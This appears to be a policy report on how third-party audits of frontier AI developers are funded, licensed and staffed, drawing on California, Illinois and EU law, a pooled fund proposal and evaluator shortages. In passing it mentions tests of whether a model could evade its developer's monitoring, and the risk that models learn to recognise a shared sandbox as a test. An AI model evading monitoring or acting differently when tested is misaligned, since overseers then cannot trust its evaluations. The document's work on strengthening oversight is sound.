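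Model developers pay Vals AI to test their models. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to a student paying to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison is partly reassuring because Vals AI keeps its questions private, so a developer can't train its model on the answers. But losing one of the few frontier developers could hurt Vals AI badly, while the SAT has so many customers that losing one student makes no difference.

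Vals AI also sells to other customers who use its results to choose a model, and it has started a programme for US federal agencies. These customers want accurate results, which gives the company a commercial reason to be strict. But they may care more about whether a model can do legal or financial work than about whether it could evade its developer's monitoring, so they may not pay for the tests a safety audit needs.

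LMArena, which ranks models by asking users which answers they prefer, raised $150 million from investors in January, more than twice METR's commitments (LMArena, 2026). The deal valued the company at $1.7 billion, more than 50 times its annualised sales, which had passed $30 million the previous month. OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations to improve their models. To justify its valuation, LMArena has to keep growing quickly, and the developers it ranks are among its main customers.

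A commercial evaluator's owners may also hope to sell it to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale on that scale would outweigh almost any audit fee. A contract could bar the developer from buying its evaluator during the audit and for a year or two afterwards.

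### Public money

A government can pay evaluators without requiring them to please a developer. METR already receives some public money. It counts the UK's AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

Public funding exposes auditors to political pressure instead. A government that wants its AI companies to outcompete foreign ones may not welcome a report that delays a release, and a new government can cut the budget. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he'll leave the companies to their own devices. An American evaluator would therefore be unwise to rely on a new federal programme to pay its staff in 2027.

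### How a pooled fund would work

The most detailed alternative to direct fees is the AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025. It would work as follows:

1. **Developers pay in.** Each leading company contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05%, which they put at about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500. Philanthropists could add more.
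2. **An independent nonprofit holds the money.** It takes advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide the first payment, perhaps by enlarging its AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute originally ran.
3. **The fund decides who qualifies.** Evaluators need a record of finding faults in AI systems and good security, and they choose from a set of approved methods that changes with the technology.
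4. **The fund selects and pays the evaluator.** The developer provides secure access but doesn't choose its examiner or negotiate the fee.
5. **The fund protects and rotates evaluators.** They can report interference through a protected channel, companies that retaliate face sanctions, and an evaluator working with a single company moves on after a set period.

If five developers joined, the fund would collect $50 million to $250 million a year. That would pay for roughly five to 25 programmes like the one in the example budget, at first-year prices. Those programmes would employ 90 to 450 people, far more than the field could supply at first, so the fund would have to spend some of its early money on training. Anthropic's framework similarly recommends support for new organisations that want to become evaluators.

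Some developers rent most of their computing power from other companies, so their capital spending may be small. If the formula counts only capital spending, a developer that builds its own data centres would pay much more than an equally advanced rival that rents. Counting all spending on compute, rented or owned, would be fairer.

### Where the fund could fail

Companies that pay into a pooled fund could still influence it. Suppose five developers each contribute $20 million a year and one threatens to leave after a critical report. The fund would risk losing a fifth of its income, and its managers might start choosing more lenient evaluators. They could resist that pressure more easily if each company had paid three years' contributions in advance.

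Relying on one fund also concentrates power. An evaluator that offends a client today can look for another, but if the fund paid for nearly every audit, an evaluator could lose all its work by offending the fund's managers. Publishing the reasons for each selection would help, as would letting donors pay for audits the fund declined.

Free-riding is a problem as long as membership is voluntary. A developer that stayed out would save its contribution and could still benefit from public confidence in the industry and from any test methods the fund paid to develop. The saving is only $1 for every $2,000 of capital spending. Developers would probably be more tempted by the chance to avoid an examiner they hadn't chosen, so the companies most in need of an audit might be the least likely to join.

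Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will eventually charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments, which would reward joining. They acknowledge insurers find it hard to price risks that could affect the whole world at once, and they want stronger liability laws to support the incentive. A legal duty to contribute would address free-riding more directly.

The fund's main strength is that it stops developers from choosing their own examiners. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, supports pooled payments for this reason in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She compares the current system to the bond-rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

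Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. No such system existed in September, when Anthropic itself chose and paid Faculty. Random assignment would also work poorly at first in narrow specialties. If only two organisations could assess a model's knowledge of pathogens, the developer would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred.

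The fund would also need to control other payments. If a similar fund had chosen and paid Enron's auditor, Enron could still have paid Andersen for consulting. An AI fund that hired Faculty to examine Anthropic would not affect Accenture's Claude business. The fund could exclude evaluators that do significant other business with the company being audited, but in a field this small, it might lose some of its largest candidates.

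An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. A developer could object to the fund's chosen evaluator on security grounds, delay its access or answer its questions slowly. The fund could allow each developer one objection per audit, publish the reason and then send the next evaluator on its list. If the developer refused that one too, the fund could publish the refusal, but it would need legal authority to force the developer to grant access.

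## Public institutes, licensed auditors and legal duties

A government that wants audits to continue even if a developer ends a contract or a donor stops giving can employ evaluators itself, license private ones, or require developers to hire them. By late 2026, Britain, the EU, the US government and several American states had each tried at least one of these approaches, although the first American requirement to commission an audit doesn't take effect until 2028.

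### What public institutes can demand

The UK's AISI and the American CAISI test models by agreement with developers. Neither has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI depend on those companies' continued cooperation. Because the institutes are publicly funded, a developer can't cut their budgets, but it can still send them a model late or incomplete, as happened to AISI with GPT-5.5.

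The EU AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which runs the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations it can require access to the model through an API or other means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, about 150 times the annual cost of the 18-person audit programme described earlier.

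| Institute | How it gets access | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Agreements with developers | It has no power to insist |
| US CAISI | Agreements with developers | It has no power to insist |
| EU AI Office | Cooperation, backed by the AI Act | It can demand access, and the Commission can impose a fine |

The Commission's right to appoint experts could matter as much as the fines. An evaluator working for the Commission would have access that the developer couldn't withdraw, and wouldn't depend on the developer to invite it back. But the Act gives the Office this power to investigate particular doubts and risks, and doesn't oblige it to examine every developer on a schedule. The rules also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they reach models used only inside the company, which were the subject of METR's four-company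 pilot.

### How California will designate auditors

California has chosen to rely on private auditors and to check their credentials. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets out how the state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge. The process will work roughly as follows:

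1. The agency consults working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and publishes its criteria.
2. An auditor applies. It describes its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and supplies documents so that the agency can check its claims.
3. The agency considers at least whether the auditor can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control.
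4. If the agency approves, the auditor becomes a designated IVO. It may charge the companies it assesses a reasonable market rate, but no payment may depend on the result.
5. Each year the IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any relevant changes to its governance and funding.
6. The agency can suspend or end the designation. Its procedures must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

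An IVO's annual report is about the IVO, so the public won't necessarily learn from it what the IVO found at any developer.

Existing evaluators could have trouble meeting the independence test in SB 813, under which the agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the model it used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Free credits on that scale might count as dependence. If METR's three investigators had all worked full-time for six weeks, their labour would have cost $180,000 at the rate assumed earlier, less than half the value of the credits.

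The agency would also have to decide whether a cybersecurity lapse, such as the theft of METR's key, justified suspension. The field is so small that suspending one leading evaluator could stop work at several developers at once, so the agency may hesitate to use its main sanction unless another IVO is ready to take over.

SB 813 also doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The law does offer one modest incentive, which is that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A careful developer might therefore want a good audit on file, but a critical one could help the plaintiff.

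The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may conduct audits. It creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting a "covered" audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only tests what a model can do might therefore not need to register.

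Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors may not look for, negotiate or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts would have required auditors to wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, and a company's former employees to wait 12 months before auditing it. The legislature's weaker rule keeps more people available for audits but makes auditors somewhat less independent.

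Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the registry's reporting and independence requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. These firms already have many people who can check records and controls, but few who can test a model for deception.

Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure roughly equals the first-year cost of the illustrative audits of five developers. The comparison is loose because the registry covers auditors of many kinds of AI, but a state with few developers could easily spend more on supervising auditors than on audits.

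SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish the IVO criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until January 2029 to open the registry. Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom moved these deadlines up to 1 May and 1 December 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order does not move up the ban on unregistered auditors. Most of this work will fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who could revoke the order but would still have to meet the deadlines in the laws.

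### California's November recommendations

The same order asked for advice on whether every large frontier developer should have to host IVOs onsite for periodic audits. The Government Operations Agency published its report on 16 November. The agency worked with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement calls this "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight", but its list of proposals doesn't include a requirement that evaluators work onsite. A developer might be able to comply by giving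 them continuous remote access.

Under the proposals, the IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, assess companies continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Access to unredacted findings would fill a serious gap, since Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of the company's research speed. A regulator with the full version could judge whether the public summary was fair, even if it had to keep the evidence secret.

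CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two further proposals. The state would license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers no longer chose their own. Assignment would also make scheduling easier, because an official who could see every IVO's workload could avoid sending all the biologists to one developer in the same month.

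None of this is binding. California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. If they made audits compulsory as well as licensing auditors, a licence would matter much more than the optional designation in SB 813. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but the statement CalMatters quotes contains no similar promise about audits.

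### Duties that recur every year

Illinois has already enacted a compulsory audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers' safety practices (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first two, California and New York, require companies to publish information about their safety work but not to have it audited.

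The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. A company that first qualifies in 2028 would have 90 days to find a suitable auditor before the duty applied, which is a short time because most evaluators are already busy.

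The duty covers only frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all earn far more. But a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue could train a frontier model without needing an audit.

These audits check compliance, and much of what they check will be the developer's own work. Each large developer must write a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of using its models internally. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed every step of a weak framework. Checking whether a company keeps its promises would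 still be useful, since none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has that job.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process. A developer that can't find a qualified evaluator can proceed without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

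The first exception saves work on minor updates, but its effect depends heavily on who decides that two models are similar. The second becomes easier to use as evaluators get busier. If the Illinois audits occupy many of them in 2028, developers in Europe will more often be able to claim, perhaps truthfully, that nobody was available. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

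Congress has not passed an equivalent. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has called for a committee vote. A federal law could replace several state audits with one. It could also make matters worse if it gave the testing to CAISI without enough staff.

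### How many evaluators the duties would need

The next table gives rough estimates for five developers, using the earlier assumptions of 30 audit weeks per person a year and a 50% margin for reporting and follow-up. The smaller Illinois figure assumes 30 person-weeks per audit, the low end for AAL-1, and the larger one assumes 100, as in an AAL-2 audit. The EU estimates use the earlier figure of about 17 major releases a year. They assume outside evaluators test each release for the Code's four main risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), at six person-weeks per risk.

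| Duty | Audits or tests a year | Person-weeks | People, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, limited audit | 5 | 150 | 8 |
| Illinois, deeper audit | 5 | 500 | 25 |
| EU Code, half of the tests exempt | 34 | 204 | 10 |
| EU Code, no exemptions | 68 | 408 | 20 |
| Teams of six at each developer, if California required them | Continuous | – | 51 |

The existing duties in Illinois and the EU would together require between 18 and 45 people, and the field probably has that many. It has a few dozen evaluator organisations. If there were 30, with an average of five people each who could work on a frontier audit, the total would be 150, and the existing duties would occupy 12% to 30% of them. Adding onsite teams in California would raise the number required to about 96, or nearly two-thirds of the field, not counting any voluntary work or research.

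But the annual average understates how many evaluators are needed in the busiest weeks. If all five developers left a deeper Illinois audit until the last quarter of the year, the evaluators would have to fit 500 person-weeks of work into 13 weeks. That would take 38 people working on nothing else, more than twice the 17 needed if the audits were spread through the year. Both figures leave out the margin. Illinois could avoid much of this peak by giving each company a different due date.

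Specialists will run short sooner than one would expect from the total. Testing 17 models a year for their knowledge of biological weapons would take only five people on average, including the margin, but six whenever two models launched in the same fortnight. Conflicts of interest, such as Accenture's business with Anthropic, further limit who can do the testing.

The Illinois audits should be easier to staff than the EU tests, because accounting and security firms can do much of the compliance work. The risk is that these firms supply the whole audit team, leaving nobody on it who can judge whether the company tested its models well.

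California is short of public expertise too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the state's transparency law, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. AI companies and the state also hire from the same pool of people. By the time the report was published, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which helped prepare the November recommendations.

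### For and against compulsory audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that evaluators could criticize developers more freely. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her much the same. A legal duty would remove some of that pressure, since a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by ending its audits. It could still choose a more lenient auditor the following year, unless the state assigned auditors.

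A legal duty also helps evaluators hire. Illinois gave the field almost 18 months' notice of its first audits, long enough to recruit people and train them on real work. A voluntary promise like the White House accord gives evaluators much less reason to offer permanent jobs.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues, however, that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes in a company. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI over the summer fits his argument, since the company's lawyers might have allowed them much less access if their findings had gone to a regulator that could punish the company.

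Bauer-Kahan has the opposite worry, that companies will use voluntary tests for show, to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Two events in 2026 give her some support. Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks midway through a study, and OpenAI's embedded assessors got less access than Altman had promised. But no frontier developer has yet gone through a compulsory annual audit, so there is no direct evidence about which problem is worse.

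The other objection to legislation is that it adapts slowly. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A law written in early 2025 might have required tests of chatbots but not of swarms of agents. Voluntary arrangements have changed much faster. METR went from its pilot at four companies to six desks at Anthropic in about seven months, without any change in the law.

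Writing particular tests into a statute would therefore be a mistake. But what evaluators most often lack doesn't change with each model, so a law can set how often audits happen, how long the auditor has, who chooses the auditor and who sees the unredacted report. It can leave the choice of tests to people who can revise it every few months. SB 813 already requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. Legislators could also start with the limited audit and move to the deeper one as more evaluators become available, since auditing five developers at the deeper level takes 17 more people.

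### Sharing scarce evaluators

The easiest way to reduce the shortage is to let one audit satisfy several laws. If California introduced a compulsory audit as deep as the larger Illinois one, separate audits for the two states at each of five developers would take 1,000 person-weeks a year, or 50 people with the margin. If both states accepted the same audit, with 20 person-weeks of extra checks for California at each company, the total would fall to 600 person-weeks, or 30 people. SB 813 allows something like this by directing the agency to accept work done for substantially similar requirements where practicable, provided that the work also meets California's own requirements.

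Mutual recognition is harder between countries, because each government has to trust auditors it didn't choose. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. But O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. A narrower agreement might come first. For example, the EU AI Office could accept a British test of a model's cyber abilities while still doing its own work on manipulation.

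Governments would more easily accept one another's audits if somebody inspected the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors would need to understand frontier AI, so it would have to hire a few of the people it would otherwise supervise.

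Evaluators could also share test environments. If ten evaluators each spent 20 person-weeks a year maintaining a secure sandbox, and a shared one took 60, they would save 140 person-weeks, the yearly audit time of nearly five people. A shared sandbox that many people had tried to break would also be safer than ten built separately, which matters after the incidents at Anthropic. But a flaw in it would affect every evaluator using it, and models might learn to recognise it as a test. Evaluators would do better to share the security layer and keep their own tasks and scenarios private.

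Public compute could support this, though probably not in the way California has proposed. The November report suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud. If five companies each paid $1 million a year for an audit, a 5% surcharge would raise $250,000. That is less than the value of the tokens METR used on the Hugging Face investigation alone.

Specialisation also saves labour, and groups such as SecureBio and Apollo already concentrate on particular risks. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors by specialty. A regulator could then assemble a team for each audit instead of searching for one organisation that can do everything.

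Some duplication between auditors is worth funding. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed the September letter on standards for independent evaluators, which suggests that developers should give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If only one organisation could judge a model's biological risk, nobody could catch its mistakes or replace it if it were suspended. Two qualified teams for each major risk would be a sensible minimum. The second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests, and repeat all of them only if the first result was close to a threshold or the developer disputed it.
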